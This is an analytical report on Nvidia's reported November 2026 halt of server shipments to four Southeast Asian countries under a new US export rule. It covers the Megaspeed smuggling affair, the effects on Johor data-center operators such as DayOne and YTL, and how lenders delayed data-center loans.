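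An instruction to server makers can also block sales that Nvidia's own "no sell" list misses. Nvidia put Megaspeed on that list in June 2025, but Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from other Nvidia customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). McGuire thinks one of these suppliers may have been Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The halt would close that route only if Nvidia gave the same instruction to every company that builds or resells servers with its chips.

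Even a short halt could mean a long wait for some buyers. Demand for these machines is high, so a server maker may sell its finished stock to someone in another country. The buyer in Johor would then need newly built servers once shipments resumed. It is unknown how often this has happened.

### How the halt differs from the rule

The halt probably changed little for most buyers at first. Since November 19, Dell had needed a destination license to ship advanced chips to a Malaysian or Japanese cloud company in Johor, and BIS is unlikely to have granted many within a week. Dell would have had to hold those orders whatever Nvidia told it.

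The difference matters more for American buyers, because the rule exempts them if their suppliers file certain reports. If Nvidia stopped every order, a company such as Microsoft could be missing servers that it is legally allowed to receive for its own data centers.

It is unclear from the reporting whether the halt covers American companies' data centers in the four countries. AFP describes it as covering "buyers in" those countries, and Reuters as covering shipments to them. An American company that orders from Seattle for a data center in Johor would be covered only under Reuters' description. The largest American cloud companies buy many of their servers from Taiwanese contract manufacturers, so what Dell and Supermicro told their customers may not apply to them.

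Nvidia might have stopped exempt orders for a few weeks while suppliers worked out how to file the reports. A longer stop seems unlikely, because it would delay Nvidia's largest customers without any obvious legal benefit.

It is also unclear how many server makers are involved. The accounts name only Dell and Supermicro, but Reuters' wording, "such as Dell and Supermicro", suggests that there are others. Stopping only two would also achieve little if buyers could go to a third. The halt doesn't apply to servers with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, though AMD's advanced chips need the same destination license.

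Nobody has said publicly whether Nvidia also stopped servers that were already on a ship or plane. It may have let them arrive. The rule gives qualifying shipments until December 19 to do so, and the Financial Times' sources described orders that Nvidia would not allow to ship, which suggests machines still at a factory or warehouse.

The lack of a reported halt in shipments to Brazil is harder to explain. The rule requires a destination license for Brazil too, so if that requirement were the only reason for the halt, Nvidia should have stopped shipments there as well. It may have done so without the three sources knowing, since they may have known only about Southeast Asia. Nvidia may also have had few Brazilian orders to stop.

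Alternatively, Nvidia may have chosen the four countries because Megaspeed had operations in all of them. The white list is some evidence against this, or at least against the idea that Nvidia relied on its own view of where chips are diverted. Nvidia had tightened its checks in Japan, but Japan is not among the four countries, while Thailand and Indonesia are. The halt's list looks more like the rule's list without Brazil. Incomplete reporting is probably the best explanation for Brazil's absence, though this is a guess.

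The halt may make the largest difference later, once BIS grants a destination license. The rule would then no longer block that shipment, but Nvidia could still refuse to release it, and the halt would be the sole cause of the delay. The reports don't cover whether Dell and Supermicro are applying for licenses in the meantime. If they aren't, BIS's review, which may take 90 days, hasn't begun for their customers.

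### Why Nvidia may have stopped every order

Compliance is the only sourced reason for the halt. The Financial Times' sources said Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to follow the new rule, and TechSpot reports that how long the halt lasts depends on this work. The accounts describe the halt as Nvidia's decision and don't mention a government order. They don't explain why Nvidia stopped everything in the meantime, so the other reasons are inferences of varying strength.

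A lack of official guidance is one of them. An executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply while the 90-day clock was running. But that clock applies to the remote-access license, and server makers apply for the destination license. The complaint is good evidence that cloud companies were confused, but weaker evidence that Dell couldn't apply. The two problems overlap only for shipments that need both licenses.

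Nvidia may also have feared liability for what its customers do. The Korea Times reports that Huang told senators that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had not found proof that Megaspeed was responsible, but that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list.

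A supplier that can't see where its products end up has reason to be cautious under a rule that treats awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge. Nvidia also had reason to doubt its own approvals. McGuire, citing a New York Times report, writes that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers and no experience running data centers. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash.

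Still, fear of liability better explains halting shipments to doubtful buyers than halting them to everyone. Nvidia had recently vetted its Asian customers and removed more than half. If it trusted the results, it could have let server makers seek licenses for the rest and ship as licenses were granted. A complete halt makes more sense if Nvidia no longer trusted its checks, or if it wanted to avoid any risk for a few weeks.

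By McGuire's account, Huang refused in his testimony to take responsibility for his customers' choice of buyers. A week earlier, Nvidia had reportedly told those same customers where they could not ship. The two positions are in tension, but both can be true, because a company can be able to stop deliveries to a whole country without knowing who rents a particular server. Still, the halt weakens any argument that Nvidia has no influence over its chips after the first sale.

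Nvidia was under intense political pressure, though the effect of that pressure on the halt is again an inference. The board had reinstated Huang three days before the Financial Times published its report, and he was about to face questions from both houses of Congress. TechSpot reports that the sources saw little sign that Nvidia would hold back from carrying out the rule, although many had hoped Huang's return would loosen enforcement. On November 28, The Star's *Jensen Huang’s return steadies Nvidia* (2026) reported that congressional investigations and export-control concerns were still weighing on Nvidia's business in Southeast Asia.

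In an opening statement, the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, made the region part of the case against Nvidia by citing reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He demanded that the company preserve all related records, according to the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). With that hearing ahead, a single shipment to the wrong buyer could have been very damaging. The white list had also followed pressure from Washington, according to The Next Web. Supermicro had its own reasons to obey, since US prosecutors had charged one of its co-founders and two employees in March.

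Nvidia has a lot of business in the region to lose. TechSpot reports that it booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72% in a year. That figure can't be used to measure the cost of the halt, because it includes some revenue from Taiwan and China, and customers can pay through Singapore for machines that go elsewhere. The cost may be modest if Nvidia can sell the same chips to buyers in other countries. A cloud company in Johor with an empty hall has no such alternative, which may be why Nvidia could be more cautious than its customers would like.

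### Events up to December 6

The table separates the halt from the month's three other disruptions. Most events after November 26 concerned Megaspeed and Nvidia's past conduct.

| Date (2026) | Event | Part of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 10 | The New York Times reports on Megaspeed's ownership and its chip suppliers | Megaspeed affair | McGuire |
| November 12 | Jensen Huang resigns | Megaspeed affair | The New Indian Express |
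| November 15–16 | BIS announces the November rule (its press release is dated November 15, while McGuire gives November 16) | November rule | BIS; McGuire |
| November 19 | The rule takes effect | November rule | BIS |
| November 23 | Nvidia's board reinstates Huang | Megaspeed affair | The Straits Times |
| About November 24 | The United States puts Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List | Blacklisting | Tan |
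| November 26 | The Financial Times reports the halt, and Nvidia declines to comment | Halt | TechSpot |
| December 1 | House lawmakers question Huang in private for more than 11 hours | Megaspeed affair | Mollman and Feldman |
| December 2 | Nvidia's general counsel gives testimony that contradicts Huang's | Megaspeed affair | The Korea Times |
| December 3 | Huang testifies before the Senate Banking Committee | Megaspeed affair | The Korea Times |

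The dates of the two interviews with Huang come from *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), an account in Newsweek. Press coverage of the Senate hearing dealt mainly with smuggling, Megaspeed and Huang's personal conduct. Huang insisted that Nvidia had complied with all US export controls, but that statement gives buyers no date for their servers.

As of December 6, there was no public sign that shipments had resumed or that BIS had granted a first destination license for the four countries, but either could have happened without becoming public. US law generally keeps individual license applications confidential, so a first approval might become known only if the supplier or buyer announced it. Nvidia could also end the halt with a private message to server makers, which is apparently how it began.

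More information may come from Washington. The Senate committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, if he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17. The committee could ask him how many license applications BIS has received for the four countries and how long it expects to take to process them. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has also demanded Commerce Department letters that would show what the government told Nvidia. Those letters would mainly help establish what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed.

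## Which operators and projects reported delays or changes

As of December 6, 2026, no data-center operator in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia had publicly confirmed a late Nvidia delivery, as far as press coverage and company statements show. None of the customers whose orders Nvidia reportedly stopped had publicly identified itself.

The two operators with the most coverage, DayOne and YTL, were dealing with problems other than the halt, and both had acted before the Financial Times reported it. DayOne is reportedly ending a lease with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary because the United States blacklisted it. YTL said the November rule doesn't affect its business of leasing out data-center space.

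The lack of reported delays is only weak evidence that servers are arriving on time. The tenant usually orders the servers, so a data-center operator may not know that a shipment is stuck. A privately owned AI cloud company has little reason to announce that it can't serve its customers. Only ten days passed between the first report of the halt and December 6, and a buyer with uninstalled servers in stock could have kept installing them during that time.

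### DayOne

DayOne, a Singapore company that was once an international affiliate of the Chinese operator GDS, has very large data centers in all four countries. Bloomberg reported on December 3 that DayOne was terminating its contracts with Speedmatrix, the Megaspeed subsidiary, which had rented 18 megawatts from it in Malaysia (The Business Times, *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs*, 2026). The report cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and DayOne didn't respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to a Reuters brief relayed by Coglianese (*DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

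The blacklisting most likely triggered DayOne's decision. Bloomberg's sources said the company began contacting its lenders on November 24, immediately after the blacklisting, when the November rule had been in force for five days and the halt was not yet public. Both headlines use the phrase "US chip curbs" for the cause, which could easily mean the rule, and the rule may have made DayOne more nervous about its tenants in general. Nobody has linked the decision to missing servers.

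*DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026) puts the 18-megawatt lease at under 1% of the about 2.3 gigawatts that DayOne's customers have booked. The article, from the small technology site Paktechstan, gives no source for the total. If Speedmatrix had filled the space with Nvidia's GB200 cabinets, which draw about 0.12 megawatts each, it would still have had room for roughly 150 of them, or 10,800 GPUs.

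The Entity List restricts what suppliers may sell to Speedmatrix but doesn't require landlords to evict the company, so DayOne probably had other reasons to act quickly. Malaysia was advising operators to cut off the blacklisted firms, and DayOne also had to consider investors. ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026), a fuller copy of the Bloomberg story, reports that DayOne has put a multibillion-dollar US stock-market listing on hold. DayOne may try again in 2027, but Bloomberg's sources said it would first need to remove all links to Megaspeed to win investors back.

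The paused listing could matter far more to future projects than the lost lease. At an assumed building cost of $10 million per megawatt, excluding servers, the 2.3 gigawatts of bookings would need about $23 billion of buildings and equipment, though some of these already exist. DayOne raised $4.5 billion from private investors in June, so it isn't about to run out of money, but it would have to borrow more or build more slowly if the listing never happened. No DayOne construction site is reported to have slowed down for this reason. Bloomberg gives no date for the decision to pause the listing, so it is unclear how much Megaspeed, the rule or the general mood around Nvidia contributed to it.

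DayOne told its banks that it would formally end the relationship within 90 days. Ninety days from November 24 is February 22, 2027, five days after the February 17 deadline for existing services to Chinese customers, although ChinaTechNews says the period matches the time the US government gave data centers to get a license. If Speedmatrix is still renting out large amounts of computing to a Chinese company during those five days, someone would need a remote-access license, which BIS is very unlikely to grant.

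The halt may affect DayOne when it looks for a replacement tenant. A new AI cloud company would have to bring its own servers, and unless the company is American, its supplier would need a destination license and Nvidia's permission to ship. Buying the machines Speedmatrix leaves behind wouldn't avoid the license requirement, since the rule also covers transfers inside Malaysia. The easiest replacement would be an American cloud company or a tenant with ordinary servers.

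DayOne is more exposed through its biggest customer, which Faisal says is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The rule exempts recommender systems, which are central to TikTok, so some of ByteDance's computing may not be affected. But DayOne hasn't published how much of ByteDance's space is for training or running other AI models.

In early September, DayOne also signed a memorandum with a subsidiary of Malaysia's national utility to explore building up to 1.5 gigawatts of power generation at a planned data center in Selangor. Xinhua's *Malaysian, Singaporean firms explore 1.5 GW power solution for Selangor data center* (2026) describes the agreement as a study of possible solutions. The project is years away from installing enough servers to use 1.5 gigawatts, and no change to it had been reported by December 6.

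### YTL

YTL Power, the utility arm of the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, has three data-center businesses in Johor, and the November shipment halt affects each differently. It leases space to tenants in a large park at Kulai, runs its own AI cloud there on Nvidia chips, and plans a second campus at Sedenak.

YTL came under pressure over the New York Times report on Speedmatrix and Alibaba. On November 20, it denied that its operations had helped transfer Nvidia GPUs to Chinese customers. Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China* (2026) quotes the company calling the reports linking it to the controversy "completely untrue", and The Star's *YTL Power denies links to Nvidia controversy* (2026) quotes it calling them "speculative and unsubstantiated".

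YTL's denial that it transferred GPUs doesn't quite address the accusation. A transfer usually means that the machines change hands or leave the building, while the New York Times described chips that stayed in Johor and that Alibaba used over a network. YTL could be right that it transferred nothing even if Speedmatrix rented space from it and Alibaba used the chips. Before the November rule, that arrangement was probably legal for a landlord.

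YTL also said the rule doesn't affect its co-location services, which provide tenants with space, power, cooling and connectivity. According to YTL, the rule "focuses on importers of GPUs and providers of computing services" to customers from China and other embargoed countries. The headline of SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026) describes the data centers as "unaffected by US curbs", which is broader than YTL's claim.

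YTL's reading is reasonable but leaves out two problems. BIS also names data-center operators in the rule, so a landlord can't be certain that only its tenants are responsible. The landlord is also affected if a tenant whose servers are stopped at the factory delays its move or goes bankrupt. YTL said its customers include the largest American cloud companies, which are exempt from the destination license. If they make up most of its tenants, YTL may be right that the rule costs it little.

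YTL made the statement six days before the Financial Times report, so it is not evidence about the halt. It also came about four days before Speedmatrix was blacklisted.

At Kulai, customers had contracted for 298 megawatts by March 2026, and YTL planned to expand the park from 600 to 1,000 megawatts, according to the property site EdgeProp. In August, w.media's *YTL Power and JLand to partner* (2026) gave the planned capacity as up to 1,200 megawatts. The contracts covered about half of the original plan and a quarter of the latest one. In Free Malaysia Today's *YTL Power’s Johor AI data centre campus to hit full capacity* (2025), YTL's managing director, Yeoh Seok Hong, expected the campus to be fully taken up within two years. On November 20, YTL was still confident that demand for co-location would grow.

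YTL's own AI cloud is more exposed to the halt than its co-location business. w.media's *YTL Power completes Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor* (2025) reports that the cloud runs on GB200 NVL72 cabinets in a data center that opened in October 2025. Those cabinets can keep running without a destination license. But Yeoh said at the time that YTL was discussing further expansion. YTL imports the GPUs for this business itself, so its suppliers now need a destination license for new cabinets. If YTL had cabinets on order in late November, Nvidia has probably stopped them. YTL hasn't said whether it had any on order, and its statement about co-location doesn't cover the AI cloud.

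The Sedenak campus is at a much earlier stage and doesn't need servers yet, because YTL Power is still buying the land. The company announced on August 19 that it would acquire about 145 acres, with an option on another 400 (YTL Power, 2026). The planned capacity is 1.3 to 1.5 gigawatts, according to w.media.

Limited electricity supply, as well as the chip halt, could delay YTL's data centers. In June, months before the halt, analysts at MBSB Research named extra electricity supply as one of the main challenges for YTL's plan to reach 2.4 gigawatts, according to *YTL Power berdepan cabaran bekalan elektrik bagi perluasan pusat data* (Ahmad Tarmizi, 2026) in the Malay-language newspaper Utusan Malaysia. If a hall at Kulai opens behind schedule in 2027, people may well blame Nvidia for a delay caused by a substation.

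### Other operators, and contractors

The other companies and projects in the November coverage, including Digital Halo, Aolani and a project in Thailand, mostly had problems with loans. Bridge Data Centres, which Bain Capital owns, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February, after the US investigation began. That was nine months before the rule and the halt, so neither could have caused it.

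By December 6, no operator in Singapore, Batam, Jakarta, Bangkok or Thailand's eastern provinces had publicly reported a delayed Nvidia shipment. DayOne has sites in Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore, but the Bloomberg report mentions no change to them. Much of the English-language coverage comes from Malaysian and Singaporean newspapers that were following Megaspeed's landlords, so a delay in Batam would be easier to miss than one in Johor.

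Empty racks alone are weak evidence that the halt delayed a project. Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary in early 2026, months before the halt, and found "unused racks, no Nvidia GPUs", according to a Hindustan Times headline that ChinaTechNews reproduces.

There are few figures for contractors and share prices. The Star's *Data centre honeymoon is over* (November 30, 2026) counts Malaysia's listed technology companies among those affected, especially those in the data-center business. But a fall in their share prices that week would be hard to attribute to one cause, since investors were reacting to the rule, the blacklisting and the halt within eight days. The Star also reported that one contractor, Sum Technology, won a RM48 million data-center contract around November 25. At least one client was therefore still placing orders after the rule took effect, though the parties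 had probably been negotiating for months and the amount is small next to the RM226 billion of projects that Malaysia's task force had approved.

The table lists the projects with enough detail to compare. "None reported" means that no change had become public by December 6.

| Project | Size | Stage | Main tenant or user | Reported change | Cause named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne, space leased to Speedmatrix, Malaysia | 18 MW | Leased | Speedmatrix | DayOne is ending the contracts (December 3) | Blacklisting |
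| DayOne, Selangor | Up to 1,500 MW of on-site power | Early planning | Not public | None reported | None |
| YTL co-location, Kulai | 298 MW contracted, up to 1,200 MW planned | Partly built | Several, including large US cloud companies | YTL says the rule has no effect (November 20) | November rule |
| YTL AI cloud, Kulai | Not public | Running since October 2025 | YTL's cloud customers | None reported | None |
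| YTL, Sedenak | 1,300–1,500 MW planned | Buying land | Not public | None reported | None |

### Why the stage of a project matters

A halt of a few months does little direct damage to a project like Sedenak. The developer can clear land and negotiate for electricity while BIS and Nvidia resolve the licenses. The developer may even benefit from waiting, because it hasn't yet chosen a cooling system and can still design the building for another kind of tenant. Its main risk is that a cautious customer won't sign a lease.

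Developers are more exposed to the halt the further construction has progressed. A developer with a finished shell can still delay buying the cooling and electrical equipment, which make up much of the cost. Once it has installed liquid cooling for a particular Nvidia cabinet, it has spent the money and has fewer tenants to choose from. At least 26 Malaysian projects were officially under construction in July, somewhere between these two stages. Nobody has published how many of them had halls due to open this winter, which is perhaps the most useful number for judging the halt's effects.

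A finished hall without servers is the worst case, because its operator is already paying nearly all the bills but can't yet run any computing. The causes of the delay depend on the tenant. A hall built for Microsoft may be waiting only for Nvidia to resume shipments, while an identical one for a Malaysian AI cloud company also has to wait for a destination license.

A data center that is already running keeps its income, and customers may pay more for its chips if new ones can't be imported. The losses come from expansions that can't go ahead and, separately, from Chinese contracts that need a license by February 17. An operator could therefore truthfully report that its business is unaffected while a planned second phase is stalled.

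### An illustration: a 50-megawatt hall stands empty for six months

In this invented example, a finished hall in Johor can supply 50 megawatts to servers, and its tenant expected Nvidia machines in December but gets them in June. The November reporting has included no published rent or power charge for such a hall, so both are assumptions. Rent is $100 a month per kilowatt, and reserved but unused electricity is $10 a month per kilowatt. The building cost $10 million per megawatt, or $500 million, and the operator borrowed 70% of that, or $350 million.

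The interest rate is better supported. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists US loans for AI equipment in 2026 at 7% to 16.9% a year. The cheapest relied on a contract with Meta, and the most expensive were secured on turbines and other equipment. A Malaysian bank would probably charge less for a building with a good tenant, so the example uses 7%, the low end of that range.

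| Item | Calculation | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 50,000 kW × $100 × 6 | $30 million |
| Interest on the building loan | $350 million × 7% × ½ year | $12.3 million |
| Charge for reserved power | 50,000 kW × $10 × 6 | $3 million |

If the lease starts when the hall is ready, the tenant pays $30 million for an empty room and probably the $3 million for power as well. A large cloud company could absorb this easily, but a young AI cloud company with no other income might not last six months.

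If the lease starts when the servers are running, the operator receives no rent and needs $15.3 million in cash for interest and power. It is $33 million worse off than planned, because it loses the rent and must pay for power that the tenant would have covered. That loss excludes interest, which the operator would have owed anyway, but interest is the bill most likely to cause a default. At 16.9%, the interest alone would be $29.6 million, almost as much as the entire rent.

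The operator could instead lease the hall to a tenant with ordinary servers. At $60 a kilowatt, the hall would earn $18 million in six months, minus the cost of any refit. But such a tenant would probably want a lease of several years, so the operator would miss out on the higher rent long after Nvidia resumed shipping. The lease makes sense only if the operator expects a long wait.

The servers would cost the tenant far more than the hall. At 0.12 megawatts each, about 416 GB200 cabinets would fit in the hall, holding roughly 30,000 GPUs. If each cabinet cost $3 million, the total would be about $1.25 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors, one loan to the American AI cloud company CoreWeave financed 70% of the cost of its GPUs. On the same terms, the tenant would borrow about $875 million and pay between $31 million and $74 million in interest over six months.

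The tenant would owe all of that interest only if it had already drawn the whole loan. Lenders usually release most of the money when the machines ship, so a shipping delay often delays the debt too. The lost sales are harder to avoid. At $3 an hour per GPU, with 70% of the GPUs rented at any time, the hall would have brought in about $275 million in those six months, before electricity and other costs. The tenant therefore has the most to gain from getting the servers early, though the landlord may default first.

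These figures are all proportional to the length of the delay. A three-month wait, about as long as a normal license review, would cost half as much. A ten-day wait, the longest anyone could have observed by December 6, would cost the operator about $1.6 million in rent, and few companies would announce that.

### Could half of the planned capacity disappear?

The largest estimate of lost capacity comes from the Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian project, who told Mustaffa that up to half of signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The manager blamed the new US rules, and the article appeared on November 25, the day before the first report of the halt, so the estimate isn't a forecast of the halt's effects.

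The manager did not explain how the figure was calculated, but also said that operators may have reserved half of their contracted electricity for Chinese clients. The figure, also half, probably refers to the same capacity. If so, the estimate assumes that Chinese demand for new capacity disappears and that nobody else takes the space.

Both assumptions look too pessimistic. Some Chinese customers want ordinary servers or recommender systems, which don't require a remote-access license. BIS may grant licenses to others. A tenant with a binding lease may keep paying for a hall it can't use as planned. Some American or Malaysian customers would want the electricity, which is scarce in Johor.

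If a quarter of the Chinese half went ahead anyway and other customers took a third of the rest, the loss would be 25% of signed capacity instead of 50%. These shares are guesses, but they show how much the 50% estimate depends on assuming that nobody adapts.

The estimate could also be too low because it covers only Chinese customers, while the destination license and the halt also affect Malaysian, Japanese and European ones. If BIS took a year to process each application, or if Nvidia refused to ship even with a license, much of the non-Chinese half would also be at risk. More restrictions may follow. Wen reported on November 18 that US lawmakers were pushing to add several export-control measures to the annual defense bill.

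Other people in the industry told Mustaffa that the damage would be uneven and that data centers with existing customers and a broader range of services might be spared. Their view is mostly compatible with the former manager's, which was about capacity that doesn't exist yet. A data center in Johor that hosts social media and online shops could do well next year even if the plot next door stays empty.

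Samuel Tan, who runs the Johor property consultancy Olive Tree, took a middle position in the same article. He said capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective," and that projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also singled out projects that depend on Chinese demand, and added that the industry already faced questions about financing and returns. Some of the weakest projects might therefore have failed even without a new rule.

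Bankers had told Teoh on November 13 that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian projects had stalled. This seems to support the former manager, who gave a matching fraction, but a stalled loan can restart, and the bankers spoke before BIS announced the rule. Both fractions are at best rough impressions of worries in the same market.

Half of "signed future capacity" is also difficult to convert to megawatts, because nobody publishes a regional list of signed contracts. Half of the 7,000 megawatts that JLL counts as planned in Johor would be 3,500 megawatts, but many of those projects may have no tenant. BMI's lower forecast for Johor, which is mainly about electricity, is an average of 3,400 megawatts in 2031. That would require about 4,900 megawatts of capacity running at 70% of full power, so about 30% of JLL's total could still be missing in 2031. A count of cancelled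 projects would overstate the effect of US policy unless it allowed for this shortfall.

The former manager's figure is therefore best treated as close to the worst case for Chinese demand. The first solid evidence may come from the electricity contracts. An operator that no longer expects its Chinese tenants must either pay penalties for unused power or give some of it back, and in Johor another developer might want the returned power.

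## How lenders responded and which loans were delayed

Lenders began holding back money for Southeast Asian data centers before the November rule took effect, and well before the first report of the halt. By December 6, the press had named five loans, totaling about $10.9 billion, for projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia that lenders had delayed, reconsidered or declined to join. None of the reports mentioned a cancelled loan or gave the halt as a cause.

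### How a chip loan works

For a large loan, one or more arranging banks usually agree on terms with the borrower and then invite other lenders to take parts of the loan, which is called syndication. Bridge Data Centres, the Singapore operator that Bain Capital owns, borrowed $2.8 billion this way in 2025 for its Malaysian business. Citigroup and JPMorgan committed $120.28 million each, according to The Star's *Bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips* (2026). China's Industrial Bank put $142 million into what was apparently the same loan, according to its statement, CIB (2025). If those shares were typical, the loan needed about 20 lenders.

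Banks have long been the main lenders to large projects, but private credit and infrastructure funds now lend too, according to a lawyer cited in The Edge Malaysia's *AI boom turns Asian data centres into magnets for loan deals*. In some deals the arranging banks underwrite the loan, which means they promise the borrower the whole amount and keep any part they can't sell to other lenders. If another lender backs out, the arrangers carry more of the risk than they wanted. Without underwriting, the borrower may not get the money.

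After signing the loan, the borrower draws the cash in stages, for example as each batch of servers ships, and has to meet conditions before each draw. An AI cloud company that arranges a $300 million loan for three equal batches would owe only $100 million if something stopped the second batch, but it may already have leased a hall big enough for all three.

*Natixis applies commodity trade finance structure to US$3.1bn Zankore AI loan* (Gonçalves, 2026) describes how the French bank Natixis protected its part of a loan to Zankore, an Indonesian AI cloud company. Natixis has a claim on the GPUs, on Zankore's main contracts and on its "take-or-pay" agreements, under which customers pay for computing whether or not they use it. These payments repay the loan. A Natixis banker compared this to lending money to an oil or metals producer against its future exports. In both cases, the lender depends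 on delivery to a buyer who has already promised to pay.

The operator's building loan depends on the same customers less directly, since the cloud company uses their payments to cover its rent. In a guide for developers, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) attributed the heavy investment in Asian data centers partly to their stable, long-term cash flows "once operational", a stage an AI data center may never reach without chips.

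### Where a missing license breaks the loan

If BIS refuses a destination license, the servers don't ship. The lender then has no GPUs as security and the customer has nothing to pay for, but the lender can still refuse to release the money. The lender is worse off if the chips are already running and the cloud company can't get a remote-access license for its Chinese customer, because the borrower has spent the loan and may lose the income that was supposed to repay it.

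In KrASIA's *Asia's AI data center financing gets complicated*, Vivian Wong, an analyst at the research firm DC Byte, said banks that lend to data-center operators worried that Chinese tenants might be unable to get advanced GPUs, in which case the lease "might go down the drain".

GPUs in Malaysia are probably also worth less as collateral than they were before the rule. A lender normally recovers money from a failed borrower by selling the equipment, but selling it to another Malaysian company now requires a destination license. The lender could look for an American buyer or get a Malaysian permit to ship the machines elsewhere. Either way, it has fewer possible buyers when it needs to sell quickly.

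Lenders are starting to make borrowers address these risks in advance. Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith told Reuters in early December, about a week after the first report of the halt, that lenders may require proof of a US license before borrowers can draw money for chips. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, adds that lenders may lean towards cancelling a signed but undrawn loan if an AI cloud company doesn't get its license.

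This condition is hard for the borrower to meet because the supplier has to apply for the license. The supplier may want a firm order and a deposit before it spends months on an application, but the borrower may need the loan to pay the deposit. In that case, the borrower's shareholders would probably have to take the first risk.

The reports describe loan conditions about licenses but none about the halt. While the halt lasts, a careful lender would also want written confirmation of delivery from the server maker.

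Purush also expects data-center operators to ask customers to identify who will use the computing power and to require them to report changes in ownership or use. He warned that operators who lose a major customer could still owe money for reserved power, construction and interest. An exit fee from the customer might not cover all of these costs.

### Banks were worried before November

By January 2026, US export controls already had bankers worried that Washington would scrutinize loans involving chips, according to The Star. The newspaper's examples included Bridge's 2025 loan. Bridge's Malaysian data center served ByteDance and had service contracts with Megaspeed.

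Citi and JPMorgan later added export-control terms to a new loan that Bridge was seeking. *Citi and JPMorgan reportedly add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) relays a November 18 Bloomberg report that the banks did this before the news of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. The terms therefore also came before the rule, the blacklisting and the halt, and the most likely reason for them is the long-running Megaspeed investigation.

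Some of the caution had nothing to do with chips. On November 9, a week before BIS announced the rule, Asthana's *Data centre lenders tighten scrutiny as Asia's power constraints bite* (2026) described electricity, construction readiness and the quality of tenants' commitments as increasingly decisive for financing. Banks were also trying to reduce their existing data-center debt. International Business Times' *ING Is Reportedly Selling $500 Million In Data Center Loans* (2026) reported on November 6 that the Dutch bank was offering to sell loans for American projects, including OpenAI's Stargate. Because those projects are American, US limits on chips for Southeast Asia can't explain the sale.

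Malaysian bankers said on November 13 that about half of upcoming financing deals had stalled. They were reacting to Megaspeed and to controls they expected from the US, not to the halt. Teoh reported that they thought the delays could last up to six months. An investment bank executive said that once the US opens an investigation into a company, "no lender will touch you".

### The four loans in Bloomberg's survey

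On November 25, the day before the first report of the halt, Bloomberg published a survey of four delayed loans worth about $7.8 billion. Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026) and CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) summarize the survey and attribute the delays to the November rule. On December 4, The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) identified the fourth loan's borrower as GMI Cloud.

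| Borrower | Loan | Planned use | Customer named | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | Up to $6.6 billion | Data centers in Malaysia | ByteDance, among others | Some lenders waiting for further checks; syndication delayed (December 4) |
| Aolani | $480 million | Nvidia GPUs for a data center in Malaysia | ByteDance | Work frozen (November 18); banks reassessing (November 25) |
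| Digital Halo | $372 million | Data center in Malaysia | Alibaba, among others | One bank declined to join; others still checking (December 4) |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Nvidia GPUs for a data center in Thailand | Tencent (expected) | A private credit fund stepped back (December 4) |

The rule is enough to explain all four delays, and the bankers gave it as the reason, although some lenders may have known about the halt before the public did.

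Bridge's $6.6 billion loan makes up 85% of the $7.8 billion total, so the total mostly reflects one company's negotiations. The total may also overstate how much new construction is at risk, because part of Bridge's enlarged loan may replace older debt, as part of its 2025 loan did. If the new loan repaid all of the earlier $2.8 billion, it would provide only $3.8 billion of new money.

The clause that Citi and JPMorgan added makes Bridge responsible for complying with US export controls and the Entity List. Bloomberg's sources said it was more specific than the usual sanctions terms in such loans. Sanctions terms typically concern people and companies that a bank may not deal with, while export controls restrict which goods a company may receive and what it may do with them. A data center could therefore violate export controls without dealing with anyone under sanctions.

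Accepting the clause is a serious risk for Bridge because it could let the banks declare a default if they find a breach, and a default usually allows lenders to demand early repayment. Bridge told its lenders in February that it had replaced Megaspeed with another cloud company, Zenlayer, but it may not know everything its tenants do with their servers. The risk depends largely on whether the final wording covers a tenant's violation or only Bridge's own, and the documents could still change.

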